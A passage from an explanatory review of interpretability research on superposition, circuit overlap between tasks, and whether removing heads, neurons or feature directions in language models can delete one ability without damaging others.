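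The errors are large when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each subtracts 0.81 from the other, so both readings fall to 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 from each and reads 0.62 although it is absent. Such errors are rare when features are rarely active. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active in only 2.3% of inputs. A model that used each dimension for only one feature could not represent the other three, and at least one of those three is active in 14% of inputs. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would be a poor arrangement.

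Now suppose that a developer wants to remove feature 1. The usual method is to project out its direction, which means subtracting from h whatever lies along that direction. Another feature at angle θ keeps this much of its reading:

reading left = 1 − cos² θ

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Reading left after removing feature 1's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.90 |
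| 3 and 4 | 144° | 0.35 |

Features 3 and 4 lose about two-thirds of their strength, although the developer didn't target them. The loss depends on the squared cosine of the angle between a feature and the removed one, so a feature pointing nearly the opposite way loses as much strength as one pointing nearly the same way.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that a linear map can delete one feature and leave another unchanged, unless the two lie on the same line. But the map must then amplify some other direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − cos² θ), where θ is the angle between the two features. This factor is 1.05 for features 72° apart and 1.70 for features 144° apart, and it grows without limit as the two approach the same line. In the pentagon, deleting feature 1 and preserving feature 3 fully determines the map, because there are only two dimensions,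 and this map distorts the other three features.

### Why the cost shrinks in a wide model

Real models have far more dimensions, often 4,096 in the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter model. Any direction's squared cosines with 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared cosine with a random direction is 1/4,096 on average. Projecting out one direction therefore reduces an unrelated feature's reading by about 0.02%, and projecting out 100 such directions would reduce it by about 2.4%.

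Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that the directions of trained features overlap much as random directions do. In their version of the toy model, when all the features are in superposition, the squared overlap between directions falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. Four families of open language models matched this pattern. If this pattern holds generally, the same removal should cause less incidental damage in a wider model.

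The total damage doesn't disappear, however. In the pentagon, removing feature 1's direction erases all of feature 1, 0.10 of each neighbour and 0.65 of each of the other two. That adds up to 2.5 features' worth, which is five features divided by two dimensions. Likewise, if a model packed 40,960 features evenly into 4,096 dimensions, removing any feature's direction would erase ten features' worth. One would be the target, and the other nine would be spread so thinly over the remaining 40,959 features that later layers might not be affected.

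A neuron is also a single direction in its layer, but removing it does more concentrated damage because features tend to line up with neurons. When the Anthropic researchers added a ReLU to the toy model's hidden layer, some neurons came to represent one feature and others several, and neurons with several features became more common as features became rarer. Deleting a neuron that represents several features removes most of their strength at once. An attention head covers more than one direction. In GPT-2 small, each head can write to 64 dimensions, so ablating it removes everything the model was using those dimensions of the head for.

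The estimate of 0.02% depends on two assumptions, and either can fail:

- **The removed direction carries nothing else that the model needs.** The two directions that Wang deleted from Pythia-6.9B, which also has 4,096 dimensions, were among those the whole model relied on most, and deleting them ruined its predictions on ordinary text.
- **The other features are not close by.** A feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the deleted one loses 25% of its reading, and at a cosine of 0.9 it loses 81%.

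Features with related meanings don't always lie close together in the toy model. When the model had enough dimensions, it placed features that tend to occur together at right angles. With fewer dimensions, it put them side by side, and with fewer still, it merged each pair into one direction, so that removing either feature would remove both. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions, because they could share a dimension without interfering.

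If language models do the same, removing a feature may do the most damage to features that rarely appear in the same text as the removed one, and a developer would be unlikely to think of testing those. But this evidence comes from small networks with artificial data, and how often features appear together is not the same as how similar their meanings are.

### Most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have several functions

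The toy model shows that superposition can happen, and there is evidence that unrelated functions share heads in a real model too. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the layer's 12 heads. Each feature's direction therefore has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes:

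head's share of a feature = length of the head's slice / total length of all 12 slices

For each head, they took the ten features in which it had the largest share and judged whether the ten were related. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

To check this without the autoencoder, they chose head 10.2, whose features suggested two very different functions. One is copying a digit from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" is followed later by "Image 5/8". The other is continuing the string of letters and digits at the end of a web link. They wrote test prompts for each function and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

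A circuit search would probably put this head in both circuits, making the two tasks seem to have something in common. They may, at a very abstract level, but recalling an "8" from a caption isn't obviously the same thing as producing plausible characters for a link.

The 90% figure is less certain than the result for head 10.2 because it rests on the researchers' own reading of a small sample of features. They acknowledge they may have missed some heads with a single function. The method also assigns ten features to every head, even if other heads contribute more to some of them. The autoencoders are also imperfect, since replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's version preserved between 76% and 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions.

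Kissane and colleagues also found that two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, behave differently. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7 even when only one token of the earlier passage had recurred. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 in that case but above 0.7 once two or more had recurred. The researchers then changed one token in real text to shorten a longer match to a single token. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. A head that looks like a backup may therefore work only on some inputs.

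Their result on the name task bears more directly on whether shared heads do the same work. Earlier research had found that the signal induction heads add to the repeated name includes some information about position, but had not identified what that information was. The autoencoder revealed three important features in layer 5, all concerning whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and", as in "John and Mary".

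To test this, the researchers took the two layers that contain induction heads and replaced their output at the second mention of the name with output from altered prompts. They measured performance on a scale where 100% is normal performance and 0% is performance with that output set to zero.

| Change to the prompt that supplied the output | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| New names, filler text at the start and more filler between the two mentions | 93% |
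| Only "and" changed to "alongside" | 43% |

In the name task, the induction heads that continue repeated text seem to contribute a much more specific signal about the word "and". If another task's circuit includes these heads, the overlap score can't show whether that task uses the copying, the signal about "and" or something else.

### Separate directions within one head

Kissane and colleagues looked for features in the output of whole layers. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) instead applies singular value decomposition to the weights of each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small. This splits a matrix into a sum of simple operations, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. The input directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. The matrix that determines where a head attends splits into 64 such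 operations.

To find which of these a task needs, they assigned each one a number between 0 and 1. They then trained these numbers to keep the model's predictions the same while lowering as many of them as possible. For most of the matrices, lowering the number gave the operation activity from a corrupted prompt, as in patching, instead of deleting the operation.

| Task | Directions turned off | Accuracy, before → after | Same top prediction as the intact model |
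|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91% | 79% → 70% | 77% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 97% | 77% → 75% | 86% |
| Greater-than | 95% | not measured | 33% |

The pronoun task clearly needs only a small fraction of the directions. The evidence for the greater-than task is much weaker, because the reduced model's top prediction matched the original's only a third of the time.

Ahmad and colleagues then studied head 9.6, one of the mover heads that copy the answer in the name task. Three of its directions seem to have separate roles:

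- One is strongly active on the first token of the text and hardly at all elsewhere.
- One separates names from actions. Its activity averaged +3.5 on names such as "Mary" and −4.4 on verbs such as "went".
- One is active on names and often stronger at the first mention. For "Kevin" it was 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

This shows that one head can process several properties of a sentence along different directions. It is weaker evidence that the head serves unrelated tasks, because all three roles could be part of choosing a name. The researchers also inferred the roles mostly from observing when each direction is active, and they acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes. Their causal evidence comes from the pronoun task, where they found directions that favour "he" or "she". Changing only the activity along those directions switched the model's pronoun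 every time.

A developer could therefore, in principle, remove one function of a head and keep the rest. Consistent with this, Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks overlap heavily in their components but barely in their neurons.

### Training models with fewer connections

Directions are hard to find in a trained model, and superposition also affects the connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider weights that reflect interference a central obstacle to moving from explaining how a model handles one prompt to explaining its circuits in general. An alternative is to train a model that has less opportunity to mix functions from the start.

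Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while every other node was held at its average activity. A node is a single neuron or a single channel of a head or the residual stream, so it is much smaller than a component. When the sparse model and a normal, dense model had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Deleting a circuit's nodes severely damaged the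 model's performance on that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another records whether it is single or double.
2. Near the end of the model, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward.
3. The copied signal determines which mark closes the string.

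Two small circuits could use the same nodes, so smaller circuits are not necessarily more separate. The two neurons and two attention channels central to the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. In a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested, six channels have 283 connections, and the circuit needs only four. Gao and colleagues report that some nodes have one meaning across all the training text. But in more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also serve other tasks, though much less than in dense models.

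A single task can also have several circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups depending on how the prompt was phrased, with almost no overlap between the groups. They then tested whether sparse training, which makes circuits smaller and easier to read, would lead a model to use one circuit for all phrasings, and found no strong evidence that it does. A developer who removed one circuit, even from a sparsely trained model, might therefore leave the model able to do the task when the prompt is worded differently.

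Sparse training also seems to make individual weights easier to understand. In a dense model, a single weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

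Another option, which takes less compute, is to make a trained model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to do this for attention that is meant to preserve performance. In GPT-2, only 40–50% of the most important heads for the name and greater-than tasks were the same before and after the extra training. The positions the heads attended to overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for random pairs of heads. The extra training reorganised the computation, so a circuit in the sparse version isn't a reliable guide to what the dense original would lose if an ability were removed.

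### Features that training hides but does not delete

Developers usually try to remove knowledge by training the model further, without first finding the directions involved. They generally judge this process, called unlearning, by whether the model still produces the unwanted answers. Samanta and colleagues tested whether that check is enough, using a version of the toy model with 16 features and four dimensions, in which they could track every feature exactly. They tried to remove one feature, B, while keeping another, A, that pointed in exactly the opposite direction.

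Before any change, the model scored 0.85 at distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Change | Detection of B from the output | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.020 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.50 | 0.046 |
| Train the output to stop reporting B | 0.50 | 0.020 |

Removing B's direction more than doubled the error on A, as the geometry predicts when 1 − cos² θ is zero, meaning that A and B lie along the same line. Training the output left A unharmed and hid B from the output, but B remained in the model's internal activity because the researchers kept the compression step fixed in this experiment. A simple classifier trained on that activity detected B with a score of 0.87. The model's own ability to report B was also partly recoverable, reaching 0.82.

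A small output can also be misleading because it may still indicate whether a feature is present. When a smoother function replaced the ReLU, the same training shrank B's output to about a twentieth of its usual size, but the output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it as well as before.

The result changed when Samanta and colleagues also trained the compression step. They trained the model only on the other 15 outputs, with no penalty for outputting B, and B's direction shrank to about a hundredth of its original length. When they repeated the training with B absent from every input, its direction kept its full length.

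The reason is interference. B occurred independently of the other features, so its activity couldn't help to predict them and could only disturb them. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the disturbance adds this much to the error:

extra error = (variance of B's strength / number of outputs) × average squared disturbance per unit of B

Training on the other outputs reduces this error by weakening B. So continuing to train a model on the outputs it should keep can weaken a feature that shares dimensions with others, at least when that feature doesn't help predict those outputs. The proof doesn't cover features that do help, such as one for a subskill that many tasks share.

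Even then, a trace of B remained. The simple classifier now did no better than chance, but a more flexible one scored 0.72, compared with 0.93 before the researchers suppressed B. Adding a little noise to the internal activity reduced that score to chance too, so the remaining trace was faint and easily disrupted. One classifier's failure to detect a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature has been deleted.

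Samanta and colleagues imposed the opposite directions in their main experiment, but some models also learned such pairs without this constraint. When A and B occurred independently, 13 of 240 trained models placed them in nearly opposite directions. When the researchers made them occur together as rarely as the set-up allowed, 116 of 240 did. These are tiny networks with artificial features, and the researchers don't claim that unlearning works the same way in language models.

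## Six tasks compared: shared heads and layers, separate neurons

If superposition is why unrelated tasks share heads and MLP blocks, removing only one task's neurons should damage other tasks much less than removing whole heads and blocks. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in five models, and their results fit the prediction fairly well. A task lost about as much accuracy when they removed another task's heads and blocks as when they removed its own. When they removed neurons instead, a task lost much more accuracy from the removal of its own neurons than from the removal of another task's.

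### How the comparison worked

The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B. Each task had 1,000 examples for finding circuits and 200 others for testing.

| Task | What the model must do | How the corrupted prompt differs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | Different numbers |
| Boolean logic | Evaluate "true and (false or true)" | One change that reverses the answer |
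| Names | Say which of two people received something | The two names swap roles |
| Colours | Pick the lettered option that gives an object's colour | The options are in a different order |
| Easy science and hard science (two tasks) | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The options are in a different order |

The corrupted prompts limit what the search can find. For the science questions, the original and corrupted prompts contain the same question and possible answers. The search is therefore more likely to find parts that connect the right answer to its letter than parts that recall the science, which may behave much the same on both. A developer who wants to remove scientific knowledge cannot assume that these circuits contain it.

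Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from circuits for single examples:

1. For each example, score every unit and keep the top 10%.
2. Keep the units that appear in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. These form the task's circuit.
3. Calculate reuse, which is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
4. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on all six tasks. As a control, do the same with a random set of equal size.

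They did this once with components as the units and once with neurons. Neurons are a reasonable unit for a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons could reproduce nearly all of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's preference for the right verb form.

Li and Subramani also scored the units in two ways, with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), a method that Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies a change in activity by a rate, but where the model's response is curved, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. In the earlier example, a part raises the answer's score by 1 per unit of activity, up to an activity of 2. At an activity of 4, the slope is 0 but the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5, so RelP estimates that going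 from 4 to 0 changes the score by −2. This is the true effect, but the estimate is exact only because the corrupted activity is zero. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large on the name task, RelP's scores correlated with exact patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching.

The main measure of separation between tasks is the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without another task's. If addition lost 90 percentage points without its own circuit and an average of 60 without another task's circuit, its gap would be 30 points. A gap of zero would mean that addition's circuit mattered no more to addition than the other tasks' circuits did.

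### Removing heads and blocks harms every task

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse across examples | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were very consistent, meaning that different examples of a task used mostly the same heads and blocks. With EAP-IG they were also necessary, but they had almost no specificity. Average specificity was higher with RelP because of the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1. Removing the RelP component circuits did only slightly more harm than removing random components, so they are a weaker test of whether tasks depend on the same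 parts.

Even with EAP-IG, the Gemma results are weaker evidence of sharing than they seem. Any two tasks' circuits in these models had an overlap of between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and names were identical. But each Gemma model has only 26 MLP blocks, and a typical circuit contained about 22 of them and hardly any heads. Two random choices of 22 blocks out of 26 would have an overlap of about 0.73. Removing either set would also switch off most of the model's MLP blocks, leaving it able to do few tasks. The Llama and Qwen circuits are more informative because most of them contain more heads than blocks. Their EAP-IG gaps were still only −0.6 to 2.7 points.

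Li and Subramani then split each pair of circuits into shared components and components found in only one circuit. Removing the shared components caused the largest drop on every task except addition. Removing the components found in only one task's circuit usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task, so most of these components weren't specific to it in their effects.

Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when the components found only in its circuit were removed, compared with 25% for the other tasks. Addition might be easier to break, but the specificity gap, which keeps the task fixed, also suggests that addition has some parts of its own. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of components per example, addition's circuit was specific in most models. In the Gemma models, this small circuit consisted entirely of MLP blocks, mostly in the last few layers.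 At 10%, the other tasks' circuits were so large that removing them also destroyed performance on addition, which hid the difference.

### Removing neurons is more selective

The neuron circuits had the opposite pattern. Only about 4% of a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, but the gap was large in every model, at 17.5 to 43.5 points. The contrast with components also held with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, where the average gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

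Part of the contrast may come from the size of the cut. Because few neurons recur across examples, the average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained about 2,200 of the model's 239,616 neurons, or just under 1%, while the component circuits contained about a tenth of its components. Smaller cuts should do less damage to other tasks, and when the researchers kept the top 30% of neurons per example instead of 10%, the average gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points. Size doesn't seem to explain the whole contrast, though. At the 30% setting, the average EAP-IG neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained about 6% of the neurons, while EAP-IG component circuits generally had little specificity even when the researchers kept only 5% of components per example.

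The neuron circuits for the two science tasks had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56, but no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19 in any model. These low scores make the neurons look more separate than they are, because the circuits differ so much in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for hard science has 173 neurons and the one for colours has nearly 6,900. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.03.

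A direct count of shared neurons gives a different result. On average, another task's circuit contained 63 of the 173 hard-science neurons. Much of this overlap must come from the easy-science circuit, but even if that circuit contained all 173, the other four would average about 35 each, compared with about two expected by chance. By contrast, another task's circuit contained only about 3% of addition's neurons.

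The ablations also showed some sharing between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, addition lost all of its accuracy when its own neurons were removed, and the colour and science tasks lost 55–72% of theirs. Removing another task's neurons still lowered accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31%, although removing random neurons had little effect. Removing one ability this way would therefore damage the others much less than removing components would, but it would not leave them intact.

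Removing the name task's neuron circuit did not change the model's accuracy on names. The neurons that choose the name may differ from prompt to prompt, so too few recur often enough to enter the circuit. More generally, Rai and colleagues found that one task can involve several mechanisms. This and noise in the scores could each explain some of the low reuse among neurons.

### Features are no more specific than neurons

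If unrelated features often share neurons, removing features should be more selective than removing neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using published sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream after each layer into features.

| Units in Gemma 2 2B (EAP-IG) | Average reuse across examples | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100%, depending on task | −0.2% |
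| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features were no more specific than neurons. The neurons that matter most for a task may already be fairly specific to it, or the autoencoders may separate the features too poorly to help. At one layer, the autoencoder left 53% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained. The researchers kept that remainder in place during the ablations, so some of the information they meant to remove could have remained.

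The higher average reuse came mostly from addition, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. Feature circuits were also about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, but much of this difference comes from how the circuits were selected. Feature circuits were the top 10% of the 10,700 to 31,100 features whose activity changed between the two prompts, while neuron circuits were the top 10% of all neurons in the model.

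The features also help explain the result for names. The task's circuit contained 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples, and removing them left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top 10% of features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from example to example. Deleting the units that recur most often would therefore fail to remove this ability.

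### Seventeen components common to all six tasks

To find out what the shared components do, Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B. Seventeen of its 700 components were in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which is half of the model's blocks, and three were attention heads. They recorded where each head attended from the last position of 16 prompts per task:

- **Head 4.10** sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and 10% to the body of the prompt. Many models have heads like this, called attention sinks.
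- **Head 9.21** divided its attention almost evenly between the start marker and the body. On the multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer letters more than about 90% of the model's heads did.
- **Head 15.18** sent 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of heads. It sent 34% to the digits in addition, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in the name task.

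Of the three explanations for a shared part, general machinery that nearly every task needs best fits this core. Head 4.10 does nothing obviously related to any of the tasks, and MLP blocks plausibly do general work such as turning tokens into a usable form. Head 15.18 could instead provide a broad subskill, fetching the words that the answer depends on, but its attention pattern shows only where it gets information, not what it passes on. All six tasks also require the model to use particular words in the prompt, so comparing them can't distinguish such a broad subskill from general machinery.

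The researchers didn't analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which could also hold different features for different tasks. This is likely for much of what the component circuits share, because removing a task's own neurons from the MLP blocks hurt that task much more than removing another task's neurons did. But neurons exist only in MLP blocks, so this result doesn't show whether the shared heads do different work in each task.

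*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, 73% of the heads that represented a task were the same for both kinds of prompt, and those heads produced the same outputs. When different tasks used the same head, its outputs often differed, so a head that appears in two circuits may contribute something different to each.

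### Does overlap show a shared algorithm?

Several earlier studies took shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani object that these studies didn't rule out components that every task needs. Their own component circuits overlapped heavily even for addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. The 2024 comparison of tasks in GPT-2 small by Hanna and colleagues gives similar grounds for caution. Every pair of tasks had a component overlap of at least 0.25, but the overlap in connections was often only 0.05 to 0.15, and most pairs had a cross-task faithfulness near zero. The circuits for unrelated tasks shared many components but connected them differently.

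The objection is strong against the ablations in Llama-2 by Lan and colleagues, who tested only tasks involving numbers or order. It is weaker against Merullo and colleagues. Their overlap of 78% counted only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks could not have inflated it. They also used the name circuit to predict how to repair the coloured-objects task, and general machinery would not have led them to that repair. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, also did more than count shared components. They found overlapping circuits for similar ways of editing strings, and could combine circuits to represent more complex edits.

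Removing one task's components can ruin an unrelated task even when those components can't perform the second task on their own. For example, the arithmetic circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Llama could not track which object is in which box. General components could be necessary for both tasks without being sufficient for either. A successful repair or combination is therefore much better evidence of a shared algorithm than an ablation that harms both tasks.

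Li and Subramani also suggest a more favourable interpretation of low specificity. They had treated it as a weakness of circuit discovery, which assumes that tasks should have separate circuits. Training might instead lead models to develop reusable operations, such as retrieving a word or linking two pieces of information. Head 15.18 plausibly performs one such operation. This reuse could be what lets models generalise to new problems, in which case the shared core would be worth studying for its own sake. Li and Subramani don't test this idea, because they don't measure whether more sharing leads to better performance on unfamiliar tasks.

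The researchers tracked reuse between examples of the same task while OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter open model, was training. When only components that appeared in at least 95% of example circuits are counted, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and then fell. On addition, it was between 7% and 19% for most of the later training. The set of components a model uses evidently doesn't have to become more uniform across examples as training continues. But the model performed near chance on most of the tasks until the final stage, so the decline is weak evidence about how reuse relates to ability.

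*Weight Patching* (2026) found a similar mix of shared organisation and separate parts in six instruction-following tasks. The most important heads and neurons overlapped little between tasks. Restoring 2,000 neurons chosen for one task usually helped that task most, but also helped others somewhat.

### Two scoring methods, two different circuits

The choice of scoring method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task does. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits from a single method for different tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP.

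EAP-IG also tends to place the component circuits in earlier layers than RelP does. The methods agreed no better on neurons, where only the addition circuits had an overlap above 0.3 between methods. The list of 17 shared components therefore depends on EAP-IG as well as on Llama-3.2-3B. Overlaps from studies that scored components differently are not comparable.

A more accurate scoring method would solve only part of the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that scores in GPT-2 small vary between inputs even with exact patching. Researchers still have to average over a limited set of examples and choose a cutoff, and both choices can change which parts enter the circuit. Wu and colleagues argue that because no one can test every possible phrasing, researchers can't reliably use a circuit to predict how an intervention will affect a new one.

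Different circuits can still reflect one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found with copying. They found the same in a smaller test on subject–verb agreement, where a common core recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models. EAP-IG and RelP might similarly be finding different parts of one larger mechanism. That is less likely to explain the neuron results, which depend on which tasks fail after an ablation. For both methods, ablating a task's neuron circuit damaged that task far more than the others.

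## Forty-six tasks compared: sharing within a domain, separation between domains

Only two of the six tasks that Li and Subramani compared were closely related, the easy and hard science questions, so their results show little about whether related abilities share neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in much larger models. Separate networks in the human brain seem to support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people, and the researchers tested whether models trained to predict text develop a similar division. They found that the models' MLP neurons are largely divided this way, although tasks from different domains still share far more neurons than chance predicts. They didn't measure attention heads.

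### Four domains in six large models

The tasks came from four domains:

- language (8 tasks), mostly grammar, such as choosing "man" after "this" and "men" after "these"
- formal reasoning (20 tasks), covering arithmetic, logic, code and simple algorithms
- physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an object reflects or absorbs light
- social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after winning or losing a competition

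Neuroscientists have not tried many of these exact tasks on people, so their assignment to brain networks is partly an educated guess.

Every problem had two versions with different right answers, and Han and colleagues used only problems where the model got both right. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers scored MLP neurons by plain attribution patching at the last token of the prompt. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons that most supported the right answer, or 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

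They then ablated one task's neurons while the model did a different task. With subject–verb agreement as the source and a question about light as the target, the test goes like this:

1. Take the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for subject–verb agreement.
2. Run the model on a question about shining a torch at charcoal, where the answer is "absorbs".
3. Overwrite those neurons with their activity on the other version of the question, about a steel knife blade, where the answer is "reflects".
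4. Record how much accuracy the model loses on questions like the one about charcoal.

They did this for all 2,070 combinations of a source task and a different target task.

| Domain of the source task | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost by other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost by tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
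| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 2.5% |

All six models showed the same pattern. When Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, the clusters matched the four domains well, with an agreement score of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

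The averages in the bottom row depend heavily on formal reasoning because two-thirds of same-domain pairs are pairs of formal tasks. Those tasks include four kinds of arithmetic problem that each appear once in digits and once in words. If each domain counts equally, the average overlap within a domain is 11.4% and the average loss is 19.1%, so the domains are still separate, but a little less so.

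Social reasoning is the weakest case. Disabling a social task's neurons lowered performance by 7.9% on other social tasks and 2.0% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Disabling neurons from other domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7%, nearly half as much as disabling neurons from their own domain. Social tasks share significantly more neurons with each other than with other tasks, but there is little evidence that they depend on a common set.

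Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so the 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times the chance level. In the smallest model, two tasks from different domains typically share around 80 of their 1,311 neurons. Han and colleagues didn't ablate these shared neurons separately, so the neurons could support a subskill, serve a general function or represent different features for different tasks. Within a domain, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks still have less than a quarter of their neurons in common.

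### Controls for wording and ability

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words and formats. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples. To test whether this could explain the result, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks again by how similar their prompts were, using four measures. The measure that best matched the four domains, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, had an agreement score of only 0.39.

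Tasks in the same domain still tended to have higher neuron overlap after the researchers adjusted for prompt similarity. The remaining effect was 0.14 standard deviations when they adjusted for sentence meaning, and 0.38 to 0.47 when they used the three simpler measures. Similar prompts therefore probably explain part of the sharing, but not all of it.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but usually gives the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. If the vocabulary of the prompts caused the pattern, GPT-2 should show it too. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between domains, but when the researchers left out the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, which was borderline significant. They conclude that the three kinds of reasoning separate only in models that can do the reasoning. The comparison is rough,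 though, because GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so the top 0.1% is only about 37, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy.

### Language tasks in smaller models

Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for language tasks had much less in common in their 2025 study of models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks tested grammar or word meaning. The others tested reasoning, factual knowledge or keeping track of a situation, and included the familiar tasks about names, coloured objects and capital cities. Each circuit was a set of connections between components, just large enough to recover 85% of the model's performance.

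The median overlap was 0.15 between two language tasks and 0.11 between a language task and a non-language task. Clustering the tasks by overlap did not separate the language tasks from the others. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. The tasks about names, coloured objects and objects in boxes overlapped with each other by 0.27 on average, perhaps because all three involve picking the right item out of a described scene.

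Reasoning tasks written in English might share connections with grammar tasks because the model has to read English in both. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without ordinary sentences, one with sums written in symbols and one that repeats a random token. The circuits for these two tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the language circuits, so reading English can't be the whole explanation.

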